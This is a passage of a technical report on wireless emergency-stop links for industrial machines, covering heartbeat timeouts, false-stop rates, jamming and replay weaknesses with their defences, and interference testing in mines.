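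The transmission time *d* is easy to underestimate because it must cover the oldest heartbeat the receiver will accept, which may be much older than an average one. If the receiver cannot detect late messages, neither *d* nor the stop delay has an upper limit.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Radio links lose messages even when nobody is jamming them. If a transmitter sent ten heartbeats a second and the link lost 1 per cent of them, a receiver that stopped the machine after a single miss would stop it about every ten seconds. Requiring several misses in a row makes false stops much rarer, but each additional miss lengthens the timeout.

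Suppose each heartbeat has the same chance *p* of being lost, regardless of what happened to the others. The average number of heartbeats before *n* losses in a row is

(1 − *pⁿ*) / (*pⁿ*(1 − *p*))

With 1 per cent loss, three losses in a row take about a million heartbeats on average, or 28 hours. Five take about ten billion, or 32 years. At higher loss rates the times shrink quickly:

| Heartbeats lost | Average time to a false stop, 3 misses | Average time to a false stop, 5 misses |
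|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 hours | 32 years |
| 10% | 1.9 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 30% | 5 seconds | 59 seconds |

Going from three misses to five adds 0.2 seconds to the stop delay. In that time, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.4 metres and a truck at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres. The extra delay seems worthwhile on a link with 1 per cent loss. At 30 per cent loss, however, a five-miss limit would still cause about 60 false stops an hour if somebody restarted the machine immediately each time. No reasonable timeout will make a link that bad usable, so the designer has to improve the radio path.

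False stops also become more frequent as a site adds machines. A site with 50 conveyors, each with its own link, should expect one every 34 minutes if the timeout is three missed heartbeats, and one roughly every eight months if it is five.

Allowing five misses at ten heartbeats a second also puts the timeout slightly above the half-second maximum that IEC 62745 recommends. Sending 20 heartbeats a second solves this, because five misses plus the 50-millisecond margin then take only 300 milliseconds. The average time to a false stop falls to 16 years, because twice as many heartbeats give twice as many chances for a run of losses. The higher rate also uses more battery and adds radio traffic, which may itself cause losses on a shared channel.

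### Why losses come in bursts

The 32-year figure depends on losses being independent of one another, but in practice they usually are not. A passing forklift can block the signal for a second or more, and a worker can block it with their own body by turning round. At 2.4 GHz, reflections can cancel the signal in spots a few centimetres across, so a worker standing still in one may lose many heartbeats in a row. Other radio equipment also tends to transmit in bursts.

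False stops are much more frequent when losses cluster. If the average loss is still 1 per cent, but a heartbeat that follows a lost one has a 50 per cent chance of being lost too, a link sending ten heartbeats a second will miss three in a row about every 80 seconds and five in a row about every five minutes. Waiting for five misses instead of three therefore makes false stops only four times rarer, compared with 10,000 times rarer under independent loss.

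Sending heartbeats more often does little to prevent timeouts when the signal is lost in bursts. If a forklift blocks the signal for 400 milliseconds, a 300-millisecond timeout will expire whether the unit sends ten heartbeats a second or a hundred. The number of timeouts depends on how long the gaps in the signal last and how often they occur, and neither can be determined from the average loss rate, the figure most readily available from a radio's diagnostics.

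Delays cluster as well. Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications*, simulated two safety devices that sent a message every 8 milliseconds while sharing Wi-Fi with 5 to 50 augmented-reality devices. With Wi-Fi's ordinary method of waiting for a free channel, the average delay could stay under 8 milliseconds when there were few other devices, but the longest delay always exceeded 8 milliseconds.

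### Timeouts and response times in real systems

Manufacturers and researchers quote several times under similar names. The response time is usually the time from the button press to the stop over a working link, excluding the timeout, so a system with a short response time can still have a long timeout.

Cattron's Safe-E-Stop responds faster to a pressed button than to a lost link. According to its manual, the response to a pressed button typically takes 320 milliseconds, and the relays open within 500. If the link fails, the receiver opens the relays only after more than two seconds of lost communication. Cattron's *Cutting the Cord on Safety*, an article aimed at buyers, repeats the 320 milliseconds but does not mention the two seconds. A machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.64 metres in 320 milliseconds and 4 metres in two seconds.

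Two seconds is four times the maximum that IEC 62745 recommends, so a buyer should ask for the risk assessment behind it. The SIL 3 rating does not show that two seconds is fast enough. The manual gives the link-loss function about 1.6 dangerous failures per billion hours, which measures how dependably the relays open, not how quickly.

The parts for Athena's remote stop cost less than €90. The handset sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio protocols, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio. The robot stops if it receives nothing over any of the three for 300 milliseconds.

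Fabian and colleagues switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five situations. They timed how long the robot took to restore motor power after the handset released the stop, reasoning that stop and release messages take equally long to arrive. With all the radios running, the average delay was 8 milliseconds in three situations and 33 through a stone wall, with a maximum of 128. With LoRa alone, it averaged 249 milliseconds and never exceeded 268. Because they timed the release, these figures exclude the 300-millisecond timeout. If the robot were relying on LoRa when the link failed, and a heartbeat took about 250 milliseconds to arrive, the total stop delay would be around 550 milliseconds. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel about 0.8 metres in that time.

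LoRa is also a weaker backup than one might expect from the 300-millisecond timeout. Its heartbeats are about 111 milliseconds apart, so two misses in a row are enough to stop the robot. With 1 per cent independent loss, two consecutive misses would occur about every 19 minutes. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW both use the 2.4 GHz band, so interference there could easily leave LoRa as the only working link.

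A private 5G testbed gave similar response times. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) connected an emergency stop, a controller and robots through IO-Link Wireless and a private 5G network. The signal took 66.8 milliseconds on average to travel from the button to the controller and back to the machine. More than 99 per cent of signals arrived in under 99 milliseconds, and the slowest of 14,580 took 113.5 milliseconds. The longest delays in each part of the chain added up to 149.6 milliseconds.

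From this they derived a minimum safety distance of 0.3 metres for a hand moving at 2 metres per second. That covers only the time the signal takes to arrive. The real distance must be longer, because the robot also has to brake and, if the link fails, the receiver has to wait for its timeout.

Average delay is a poor guide for setting the timeout. Beuster and colleagues (2026) measured delays on Wi-Fi 6 and private 5G in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running. With safety checks and the strongest security setting they tested, Wi-Fi averaged 5.5 milliseconds and 5G averaged 31. But across all the settings with safety checks, the longest delay was about 90 milliseconds on Wi-Fi and 61 on 5G. A timeout just long enough to cover the longest measured delay could therefore be shorter on 5G.

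The advantage is plausible but not yet proven for a working factory. Ericsson and Telekom Deutschland, which sell 5G networks and services, supported the project. Each test covered 10,000 cycles, or about 17 minutes of operation at ten heartbeats a second. Tests that short could easily have missed a delay that occurs once a day and stops the machine each time.

A roaming emergency stop deliberately disconnects from one receiver and connects to the next as a worker walks between production cells. In the 2024 tests by Beuster and colleagues, connecting took an average of 0.48 seconds with a good signal, including the safety checks. At the edge of usable range, it took 2.9 seconds on average and up to 5.9. A full handover between two receivers took about 0.1 seconds longer than a simple connection under good conditions. With a weak signal, 99 per cent of handovers finished within 0.95 seconds.

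During a handover from one cell to another, the receiver misses several heartbeats in a row. With a half-second timeout, an average handover would stop the machine even though nothing had gone wrong. Beuster and colleagues suggest triggering the handover at a safe moment or in a safe area, or fitting the unit with two radios so it can join the new cell before leaving the old one.

| System | Timeout | Measured or stated response over a working link |
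|---|---|---|
| Mobile control panels (Melnyk and colleagues) | Typically under 30 ms | Not given |
| Athena rescue robot | 300 ms | 8–33 ms average; 249 ms on LoRa alone |
| Rubbish-bin robots (Bu and colleagues) | 1 s | Not given |
| Cattron Safe-E-Stop | More than 2 s | 320 ms typical; 500 ms maximum |
| Private 5G testbed | Not given | 67 ms average; 114 ms maximum |

The timeouts range from under 30 milliseconds to more than two seconds. A timeout that works well over a cable can be useless over radio. Melnyk and colleagues described safety protocols that expect a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, and warned that losing any safety message would stop the machine. At one message every 8 milliseconds, 1 per cent loss would cause a false stop about every 0.8 seconds.

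### Choosing the timeout

The timeout must be short enough for the machine to stop in the distance available, but longer than the ordinary gaps in the signal. If a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second has to stop within 2 metres, and braking takes 1 metre, that leaves 1 metre, or 500 milliseconds, for the delay before braking starts. Transmission, processing and relays take up 50 milliseconds of that delay, so the timeout can be at most 450 milliseconds.

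If measurements on site show silences of up to 300 milliseconds in normal use, a timeout of 450 milliseconds is a reasonable choice. At ten heartbeats a second, the vehicle would then stop after four consecutive misses plus a 50-millisecond margin. With 1 per cent independent loss, it would make a false stop about every 117 days.

If the worker also carries the button between cells, 450 milliseconds is too short for a handover. With a one-second timeout, the vehicle would need more than its 2 metres to stop, so the designer should consider slowing it down. At 1 metre per second it brakes in 0.25 metres, which leaves 1.75 metres for the delay, so the timeout could be as long as 1.7 seconds. That would cover nearly all handovers, but it is more than three times the half-second in IEC 62745, and the risk assessment would have to justify it. Halting the vehicle during the handover is simpler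 and avoids the need to justify a longer timeout.

### Leaving the group without stopping the machine

Several workers may carry stop buttons for the same conveyor, and they take breaks, change shifts and swap batteries. If a worker switched off a linked button, its heartbeats would stop and so would the conveyor. With five workers and three shift changes a day, this could cause 15 unnecessary stops daily.

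Cattron's Safe-E-Stop avoids this by requiring workers to join or leave deliberately. To join, a worker stands in the work area, releases the stop button if it is pressed, and holds a separate link button for more than half a second. The receiver recognises up to 15 units but links only five at once, and a sixth worker who tries to join sees a message that the links are full.

To leave the group, the worker holds the unlink button for a second until a light flashes quickly, releases it for half a second and presses it again for another second. If the second press does not come within five seconds, the unit stays linked. The unit vibrates once, briefly, when it unlinks. Requiring two presses makes it unlikely that a worker will leave the group by leaning against a railing. In Cattron's patent, the unlinking action must also differ from a press of the stop button and from a loss of signal.

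The receiver must not treat signal loss as a sign that the worker has left. If it did, and a worker walked behind a steel tank and lost the signal, the receiver would remove their unit from the group and let the conveyor run. The worker would still be beside the conveyor, with a stop button that no longer worked. The permission-to-run link would have become a send-to-stop link just when a stop signal could not get through.

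The unlink message, which a unit sends to ask to leave the link, needs at least as much protection as a heartbeat. If the receiver misses a genuine request, the machine stops at the timeout, which is annoying but safe, whereas accepting a false one leaves a worker unprotected without knowing it. The unit should keep sending heartbeats until the receiver confirms the request, and the receiver should never treat a message that fails any check as a request to leave.

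An unlinked unit looks much like a linked one, so someone in an emergency may grab it by mistake. A later version of Cattron's manual tells users to keep unlinked units out of sight, for example by turning the charger so that the red buttons face a wall. It also warns that a unit may link to a neighbouring machine. The worker should therefore confirm the connection, for instance by pressing a second button that sounds a buzzer on the right machine.

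## Checking whether jamming can block or delay a stop

Anyone who relies on a wireless stop button needs to know whether a jammer could keep the machine running after a press. On a permission-to-run link, the argument that it could not has four premises:

1. The machine runs only while it receives fresh, valid heartbeats.
2. A jammer can destroy heartbeats but cannot create them.
3. Silence beyond the timeout always stops the machine.
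4. The machine is safe once it has stopped.

If all four premises hold, jamming can stop the machine at any time, but it cannot delay a stop by more than the timeout plus the small fixed delays around it. Whether standstill is safe depends on the machine, as the walking robot and the truck on a ramp show. The other premises depend on details of the link, and a shortcut that is harmless in normal use can break one of them under jamming.

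### What jamming does to a heartbeat

A receiver can decode a message only if the message is strong enough compared with everything else on its frequency. The signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio measures this as the power of the wanted signal divided by the combined power of interference and background noise. According to *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026), a jammer makes the receiver's ratio too low for reliable communication.

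A weak jammer can interfere with the button's signal if it is close to the receiver. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the button is 40 metres from the conveyor's receiver and the jammer is 4 metres away, the jammer needs only a hundredth of the button's power for its signal to arrive equally strong. Shelving and machinery between the button and the receiver usually weaken the button's signal further, so the jammer needs even less power.

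Moving the button closer to the receiver helps for the same reason. In 2024 roaming tests by Beuster and colleagues, handovers were reliable even when the signal was as weak as it would be 67 metres from a transmitter in open air. IO-Link Wireless is rated for 10 metres in a busy factory. At that distance the signal would be about 45 times stronger, so a jammer in a given spot would need about 45 times as much power to have the same effect. This margin helps against stray interference, but a determined attacker can overcome it.

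*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes constant, random and reactive jammers. *Impact of Reactive Jamming Attacks on LoRaWAN* (2025) adds selective jamming, which targets particular devices.

| Type of jamming | What the jammer does | Effect on a permission-to-run link |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Transmits all the time | No heartbeats arrive, and the machine stops at the timeout |
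| Random | Alternates between transmitting and resting, to save energy | The machine stops if a burst outlasts the timeout; shorter bursts destroy some heartbeats |
| Reactive | Stays quiet until it detects a message, then transmits over it | The machine stops if the jammer hits enough heartbeats in a row |
| Selective | Disrupts some devices and spares others | One worker's button goes silent while the others still work |

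All four types only remove messages, apart from the negligible chance that noise forms a valid heartbeat. To send false heartbeats, an attacker has to replay recorded ones or forge new ones, which takes more than jamming.

### A press just before the jamming starts

The delay is longest when someone presses the stop button just after the last heartbeat gets through, because the machine then runs until the timeout. The conveyor's timeout is 350 milliseconds, so a jammer can delay the stop by up to that long, or 35 centimetres of belt travel at one metre per second. For comparison, Fabian and colleagues judged that the longest delays on their robot's link, about a quarter of a second, roughly doubled a person's reaction time.

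No other pattern of jamming can make the delay longer if every heartbeat carries the current state of the button and the receiver rejects old heartbeats. After the press, any new heartbeat that gets through carries the "pressed" state and stops the belt, even if the attacker let it through only to keep the timer from expiring. If none gets through, the timer runs out and the belt stops.

Designers should calculate the stopping distance from the timeout, not from the response time on a clear link. DGUV Test's *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020), which a German certification body uses, requires a product's operating instructions to give the response time in both a fault-free and a faulty state, and designers should use the faulty-state figure.

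### Stop messages that travel separately

To save battery or bandwidth, a designer might use a short heartbeat that reports only that the unit is on, and send a separate stop message when the button is pressed. A reactive jammer could then keep the machine running indefinitely by blocking only the stop messages. The receiver would still get fresh, valid heartbeats from the right unit, but they would not include the button's state.

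Encrypting the messages doesn't reliably prevent selective jamming, because a stop message may stand out by its length or by being sent outside the regular schedule. The draft second edition of IEC 62745 contains a scale for how difficult a system's signal is to identify and track. A system with a high grade would be harder to jam selectively, but carrying the button state in every heartbeat is better because it makes selective jamming pointless. The unit can also stop transmitting after it sends the stop message, so that the timeout stops the machine even if that message is jammed.

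The button state has to be in the part of the message that the error-detecting code and the authentication tag cover. In the format Beuster and colleagues used, a message can also carry ordinary process data, which neither covers. If a designer put the button state there, neither check would detect a change made by noise or an attacker.

The button must also stay pressed. If it springs back and the unit sends ten heartbeats a second, a 200-millisecond press produces only about two "pressed" heartbeats. A short burst of jamming could destroy both, and the next heartbeat to arrive would report "not pressed". The current edition of IEC 62745 prevents this by requiring the button to latch, so the unit keeps reporting the press until somebody releases the button by hand. The button must also be unable to latch without generating the stop command.

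### Several workers with one receiver

Selective jamming can disable one worker's stop button on a shared machine if the receiver uses a single timer for all the buttons. Suppose five workers carry buttons for the same conveyor, and a heartbeat from any of them restarts the timer. An attacker who jammed one button would leave its owner without a working stop, while heartbeats from the other four kept the belt running. A steel tank between that worker and the receiver could have the same effect.

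The receiver therefore needs a separate timer for each linked unit, and the machine must stop when any one unit's signal is lost, as in Stagg's patent.

### Old heartbeats accepted as fresh

Jamming cannot create heartbeats, but an attacker can replay recorded ones if the receiver accepts old messages. The attacker jams the real heartbeats and replays ones that the unit sent before anybody pressed the button. The machine keeps running because the worker's press never reaches it and the replayed heartbeats do.

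The definition of a valid signal in IEC 62745 doesn't exclude this, because it covers only the error check and the address. The draft second edition keeps that definition.

The weakness exists in real products. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) found in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* that all seven controllers they tested accepted replayed commands and that one maker's receiver accepted forged heartbeats. The researchers could also keep a machine stopped by sending false stop commands, although that attack needs a valid message, unlike jamming.

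To prevent an attacker from replaying recorded heartbeats, the designer can put a counter in every heartbeat, protect it with the authentication tag, and make the receiver reject any number it has already accepted. The counter must not repeat while the same key is in use. At IO-Link Wireless's cycle of 5 milliseconds, a 5-bit counter repeats every 0.16 seconds, so a recorded heartbeat would soon be valid again unless the underlying encryption also used a longer count. Alternatively, the receiver can send a new random number with each request and accept only a reply that includes it.

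Redundant radios can deliver old heartbeats even without an attack. On the rescue robot Athena, LoRa is much slower than the other two radios. If an operator presses the stop on such a system, the "pressed" message may arrive over a fast radio while an earlier "not pressed" message is still on its way over LoRa. A receiver that acted on whatever arrived last could briefly restore motor power. If all the radios share one counter, the receiver can recognise the LoRa message as older and discard it.

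### A relay that has lost the button

On a long conveyor or in a mine tunnel, the button's signal may need a relay station to reach the machine. If the relay creates its own heartbeats, they show only that the relay is working, not that it still receives the button's signal. An attacker can then jam the link between the button and the relay while the machine continues to receive fresh heartbeats. Counters and authentication tags don't prevent this, because the heartbeats are genuine messages from the relay.

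*On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* describes wireless bridges that connect older wired devices to the radio network. If the cable between an emergency-stop button and its bridge came loose, a badly designed bridge could keep transmitting "not pressed". The bridge should treat an open circuit as a press, as a wired stop circuit does.

Only the button's own unit should create heartbeats. The relay forwards each one with its original counter and tag, so the receiver's timer measures how long it has gone without a heartbeat from the button. If a relay has to create its own messages, it must stop sending them when it loses the button's signal. The delays then add up, so with a 350-millisecond timeout at the relay and another at the machine, the stop could start more than 700 milliseconds after the press.

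IEC 62745 similarly requires the portable unit to stop transmitting if it detects a fault that could disable a safety function. However, the standard excludes radio links between parts of a machine that are not operator stations, so it may not cover the link from a relay to the machine.

### Silence that does not stop the machine

Hoist Magazine reports that the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires a wireless control to trigger an automatic stop when correct signals fail to arrive, including when communication is lost. Ding and colleagues cut the link to the humanoid, but this tests the automatic stop only while the timer is undisturbed.

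A flood of false messages is a harder test because the receiver has to check every message before rejecting it. If the same processor also runs the timer, the overload could delay the timer too. The timer should therefore run on separate hardware, with the processor resetting it after each valid heartbeat. If the processor falls behind or crashes, the timer runs out and opens the relays, which stops the machine.

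IEC 62745 itself may also have a gap. The standard requires an emergency stop to work at all times, but it lists the automatic stop on signal loss as operational only while the wireless system is in control of the machine. Suppose a technician switches the conveyor to its wired panel while a colleague beside the belt is still wearing a wireless button. Read literally, the standard would allow the receiver to ignore a loss of signal, although the colleague still expects the button to work. Jamming could then prevent a press of the button from stopping the conveyor.

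The loss-of-signal stop should stay active while anyone relies on the wireless button, whichever panel controls the machine. If the conveyor has to run without that stop during maintenance, the technician should first collect the wireless buttons.

### A separate send-to-stop function

A machine's permission-to-run link doesn't protect a worker against jamming if the worker's stop button uses a separate send-to-stop link. Jamming only the button's frequency leaves the machine's heartbeat intact, so the machine keeps running when the worker presses the button. Caterpillar's A-Stop handset has this weakness.

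For each stop function, the assessor should check whether the machine would detect a failure in that function's own signal path. If not, the function needs its own heartbeat, or the risk assessment should assume that the stop may not work.

Adding a heartbeat is not always practical. The A-Stop has a range of about 300 metres, so a truck that needed a heartbeat from the handset would stop whenever it drove out of range. A mine whose trucks travel kilometres could not operate that way. Each truck could instead monitor the handset's frequency and stop or slow down when it detects strong interference. A distant truck might still fail to detect a jammer close to the worker, so the mine also needs to keep people and trucks apart.

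### What the IO-Link Wireless analysis found

The 2022 paper *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* rates six kinds of attack by whether they affect safety and which security goals they threaten. One of these goals is integrity, which means that nobody has altered or forged the messages.

| Attack | Affects safety | Security goals affected |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the receiver with messages | No | Availability |
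| Jamming | No | Availability |
| Replaying recorded messages | No | Availability |
| Forging messages | Yes | Availability, integrity |
| Forging messages with a leaked key | Yes | Availability, integrity |
| Taking control of a device | Yes | Availability, integrity, confidentiality |

The ratings support the argument that jamming cannot block or delay a stop, but they come from reasoning about the protocol, not from jamming trials. They depend on safety devices responding to lost or late messages by entering a safe state, in which the system does no harm. The analysis treats this response as common and does not check it on any particular machine. The "no" for jamming therefore applies to a level conveyor, but not necessarily to a crane with a magnet or a robot that has to balance.

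The scale also has only two ratings for a safety function, affected and unaffected, so a stop that jamming delays until the timeout gets the same rating as one that starts immediately.

The rating for replay depends on the receiver rejecting old messages. In the analysis's scenario, replayed messages keep the receiver too busy to process genuine ones in time, so it returns to its safe mode. But the analysis examined a version of IO-Link Wireless that had no security measures, and calls it not yet suitable for safety applications. On a link that doesn't check whether messages are new, replay can affect safety as much as forgery can.

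A good authentication tag on each message makes forgery very unlikely. With a 32-bit tag, an attacker has about 7 chances in 10 billion of guessing correctly in three attempts. After the third failure, the receiver rejects further messages from that device until somebody reconfigures it.

Without that lockout, an attacker could make about 36,000 guesses a minute at the protocol's normal message rate, with about 8 chances in a million that one would succeed. That is just under the limit of 10 in a million per minute that the analysis takes from American guidance on cryptography. To keep a machine running, the attacker would need another correct guess before every timeout. But if the system lets workers unlink by radio, one forged unlink request could be enough to disable a button.

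The lockout gives attackers another way to stop production. They might lock out a button by sending a few bad messages that appear to come from it, and it would stay locked out until a technician reconfigured it, whereas a jammer has to keep transmitting. According to the analysis, the receiver could allow ten guesses instead of three and still keep the odds of a successful forgery below 7 in a billion. A higher limit would make accidental lockouts rarer, but it would hardly slow an attacker trying to cause one.

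According to the analysis, attackers who want to disrupt production are more likely to choose jamming or flooding than forgery, because both take less preparation. The analysis rates attacks on the radio link as fairly unlikely overall, since the attacker has to be physically close. This requirement offers less protection on a construction site or a farm than in a locked factory.

An attack that affects only availability can still be serious. *Secure integration of 5G in industrial networks* (Michaelides, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) notes that industrial networks put availability and safety ahead of confidentiality, and lists jamming among the remaining challenges for 5G. The IO-Link Wireless analysis concludes that no measure within the protocol can prevent jamming or flooding, and recommends a separate listening device on site to detect them early.

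## Testing how easily interference causes false stops

A safe wireless stop can still be impractical if the site's own Wi-Fi keeps halting the conveyor. An abrupt halt can also damage the belt, and frequent false stops tempt people to bypass the system. A buyer therefore needs to know how much interference a link can withstand without causing false stops.

The most useful published example is *Wireless Coexistence in Mining* (2024), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sunderman, Coder and colleagues exposed a commercial 2.4 GHz emergency stop to Wi-Fi, using a method adapted from ANSI C63.27. This American standard for testing whether wireless systems can share frequencies is used mainly in the medical device industry.

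### The test, step by step

Radio engineers measure losses in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. dBm expresses power relative to one milliwatt, so 10 dBm is 10 milliwatts, 20 dBm is 100 milliwatts and 30 dBm is one watt.

1. Define the function that must survive. For the stop button, this was sending a stop signal if, and only if, somebody had pressed it, and sending a reset signal after its release. The words "only if" make a false stop count as a failure.
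2. Choose the interfering signal. A survey of the radio signals on site is the ideal basis, but surveys are expensive, so engineers usually work from the specifications of equipment they know is there. The team chose Wi-Fi (the 802.11n version) because mines increasingly use it, and kept its channel full of traffic.
3. Pick a test tier. Tier 1 is the most thorough and Tier 3 the least.
4. List the combinations to test. Tier 3 covered Wi-Fi at 30 dBm, with signals 20 and 40 MHz wide, at centre frequencies of 2.422, 2.447 and 2.452 GHz. Tier 2 added both widths at 20 and 10 dBm, on the middle frequency only, which makes ten combinations in all.
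5. Put each device in its own shielded box, connect the boxes by cable, and weaken the signals with adjustable attenuators to imitate distance. The team raised the attenuation from 0 to 90 dB in steps of 1 dB, on the button's side and on the receiver's.
6. Watch the receiver's safety relay for 30 seconds at each step. An indicator light wired to the relay stayed on, blinked or went out, which showed whether the link was working, intermittent or lost.

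Choosing the tier takes the most judgement. For medical devices, a guideline matches the tier to the harm a failure could cause, but there is no such guideline for machines. Sunderman and colleagues put a button in Tier 3 if it only backs up the lockout of a conveyor during maintenance, and in Tier 2 if people use it beside a running belt. They chose Tier 2 rather than Tier 1 for the running belt because it has other safeguards, but an assessor who expects workers to rely on the button could reasonably choose Tier 1.

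The middle and high frequency settings are only 5 MHz apart, so they test nearly the same thing. No Wi-Fi channel in the test covered the top 11 MHz of the band.

Testing over cables makes each step repeatable, but it leaves out the effects of antennas, walls and people. *Coexistence Testing* (Mosleh, Yoza Mitsuishi and colleagues, 2024) compared cabled tests of a commercial wireless stop with over-the-air tests in an echo-free chamber. The results were consistent, so leaving out the antennas seems to matter little.

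Thirty seconds is long enough to find the point where a link breaks down, but not to show how often a working link will stop the conveyor. A link that causes one false stop an hour would pass more than 99 per cent of half-minute tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false stops occur less than once a day, a tester needs about three days without one. A sensible test would use short steps to find the breakdown point, then run the link for several days at the settings expected on site.

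### Only false stops

Wi-Fi caused false stops, but Sunderman and colleagues never saw a button press fail to get through. A permission-to-run link should behave this way, since it is designed to halt the machine when the signal is lost.

The result is weaker evidence about whether pressing the stop button works. The paper gives neither the number of presses nor the stop delay, and on a disturbed link the timeout may have opened the relay before any stop message arrived. The number of presses matters because even 300 without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

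Interference caused false stops in other equipment too. Jacksha (2023), in *Coexistence and Safety of Wireless Systems In Mining*, presented early results for stop buttons from two manufacturers. A handheld radio set off false stops in one maker's 915 MHz model, so Wi-Fi is not the only possible cause. In another, undated set of slides with the same title, Jacksha reports that Wi-Fi also caused false stops in a remote-driving system. A wireless video system in the same tests lost its picture instead, which is worse than a false stop for an operator steering by it.

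Interference can also disable a safety system without stopping the machine. Proximity detection systems are meant to halt heavy machinery before it touches a miner, but *Exploring the Performance and Reliability of Communication Links Subjected to Electromagnetic Interference* (Zhang, Zhou and Girman, 2025) cites a case in which magnetic fields from miners' wearable dust monitors could disable that protection completely. The stop-button result therefore applies only to permission-to-run links.

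### Why wide signals trouble a hopping link

The stop system in the NIOSH and NIST study used frequency hopping, in which the button and receiver jump together between frequencies across the whole 2.4 GHz band, which is about 83 MHz wide. A narrow interfering signal blocks only a few of those frequencies, so the next heartbeat usually gets through on another one. A 40 MHz Wi-Fi signal covers almost half the band, so several heartbeats in a row can easily land inside it. The system was also non-adaptive, meaning it kept returning to busy frequencies.

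A rough calculation shows how much the width of the interfering signal matters. Suppose a link sends ten heartbeats a second on randomly chosen frequencies, loses every heartbeat sent on a frequency the signal covers, and stops the machine after five misses in a row.

| Interfering signal | Share of the band | Average time to a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1 MHz wide | 1% | 13 years |
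| One Wi-Fi signal, 20 MHz wide | 24% | 2.7 minutes |
| One Wi-Fi signal, 40 MHz wide | 48% | 7 seconds |
| Three Wi-Fi signals, 20 MHz wide each | 72% | 1.5 seconds |

These times are pessimistic, because real Wi-Fi pauses between transmissions and is often too weak to destroy a heartbeat. But the last row describes a common situation, since the 2.4 GHz band has room for three non-overlapping 20 MHz channels and a busy site may use them all. The NIOSH and NIST team tested one Wi-Fi network at a time, but the Tier 1 test of a Bluetooth device in *Wireless Coexistence of Cellular LBT Systems and BLE 5* used three non-overlapping 20 MHz signals. A buyer whose site has several access points should ask for a test like the Tier 1 test.

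### How to read the published ratios

Sunderman and colleagues summarise their results as ratios in decibels, one for Wi-Fi near the button and one for Wi-Fi near the receiver. The text defines the ratio as the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the interference. By that definition, a low threshold would be good, because the link would work even when the signal was weak relative to the interference.

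The formulas, however, subtract the loss between the Wi-Fi transmitter and the button from the loss between the button and the receiver. A result of 40 dB means that the stop system's signal could lose 40 dB more than the Wi-Fi signal did before false stops began. On this reading, a high figure is good, which fits the data because the figures rise when the Wi-Fi signal gets weaker or narrower.

The true power ratio also depends on how strongly each device transmits. The paper doesn't give the stop system's power, but if it were 10 dBm, its signal would start 20 dB weaker than the 30 dBm Wi-Fi. With a 40 dB difference in loss as well, it would arrive a million times weaker. A link could survive that only because many of its hops fall outside the Wi-Fi channel.

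The table gives four of the six combinations measured at the middle frequency. The distances are calculated for open air with the button 200 metres from the receiver, the maximum range in the manufacturer's datasheet.

| Wi-Fi signal | Extra loss tolerated, Wi-Fi near button | Minimum distance from button | Extra loss tolerated, Wi-Fi near receiver | Minimum distance from receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
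| 30 dBm, 40 MHz | 40 dB | 2 m | 49 dB | 0.7 m |
| 30 dBm, 20 MHz | 46 dB | 1 m | 64 dB | 0.13 m |
| 20 dBm, 40 MHz | 49 dB | 0.7 m | 58 dB | 0.25 m |
| 10 dBm, 40 MHz | 68 dB | 0.08 m | 86 dB | 0.01 m |

In all six combinations, the link tolerated less interference at the button than at the receiver. Wi-Fi beside the button would hardly matter if the button only transmitted, so it evidently has to receive messages too. Keeping access points away from the receiver but mounting them where people work therefore protects the less sensitive end of the link.

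A worker's own phone may also cause interference. Suppose a worker wears the button and a phone 30 centimetres apart on the same belt, and the phone transmits a 40 MHz signal at 20 dBm. By the same calculation, false stops could begin once the worker was about 85 metres from the receiver. The phone would have to keep its channel as busy as the access point did in the test, so a long video upload is a greater risk than a text message.

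### From decibels to metres

In open air, doubling the distance adds 6 dB of loss. If both paths use the same frequency and similar antennas, a difference of *X* decibels corresponds to a ratio of distances:

link distance / Wi-Fi distance = 10^(*X*/20)

For 40 dB, the ratio is 100. A button 200 metres from its receiver therefore tolerates the strongest Wi-Fi signal from as close as 2 metres, and one 50 metres away tolerates it from half a metre. Below about a metre, the results show only a trend because the formula assumes that the antennas are far apart.

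Sunderman and colleagues offer the conversion to distances only as an illustration, so these distances may be less reassuring than they look. Radio waves can lose less strength in a tunnel than in open air if the tunnel guides them along its length, or more if it absorbs and scatters them. The loss also depends on the shape of the tunnel and the orientation of the antennas.

The two paths may also lose different amounts of signal. Suppose the button's signal has to turn a corner and loses an extra 20 dB, while the worker stands in plain view of an access point. The minimum distance then grows tenfold, from 2 metres to 20. In a mine, it is better to measure the loss on both paths and compare the difference with the figures in decibels, leaving a margin. That can be difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary laboratory instruments are not allowed in the working areas of coal mines,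 where a spark could cause an explosion.

Interference underground may also be stronger than anything in the test, so testing at 30 dBm may not cover the worst case. American rules let tunnel radio systems transmit on any frequency and at any radiated power, provided the signal stays underground and causes no harmful interference. Jacksha warns that this can leave a mine with an unknown mix of radio signals.

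### Walking people and longer gaps

Zhang and colleagues ran their test in a tunnel at a research coal mine in Pittsburgh. A working mine in Pennsylvania had reported that a remote controller kept losing contact with a heavy machine, and the team suspected interference from another radio system. They built a simplified copy of the link at 915 MHz, sent about 30 messages a second, and transmitted an interfering signal on a neighbouring channel. They repeated the test with three people walking around between the transmitter and receiver.

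| Interference at the measuring antenna | Messages lost, nobody walking | Longest gap | Messages lost, people walking | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 0.02% | 0.03 s |
| 0.40 µW | 1.3% | 0.20 s | 15% | 0.87 s |
| 1.26 µW | 31% | 0.23 s | 36% | 1.3 s |
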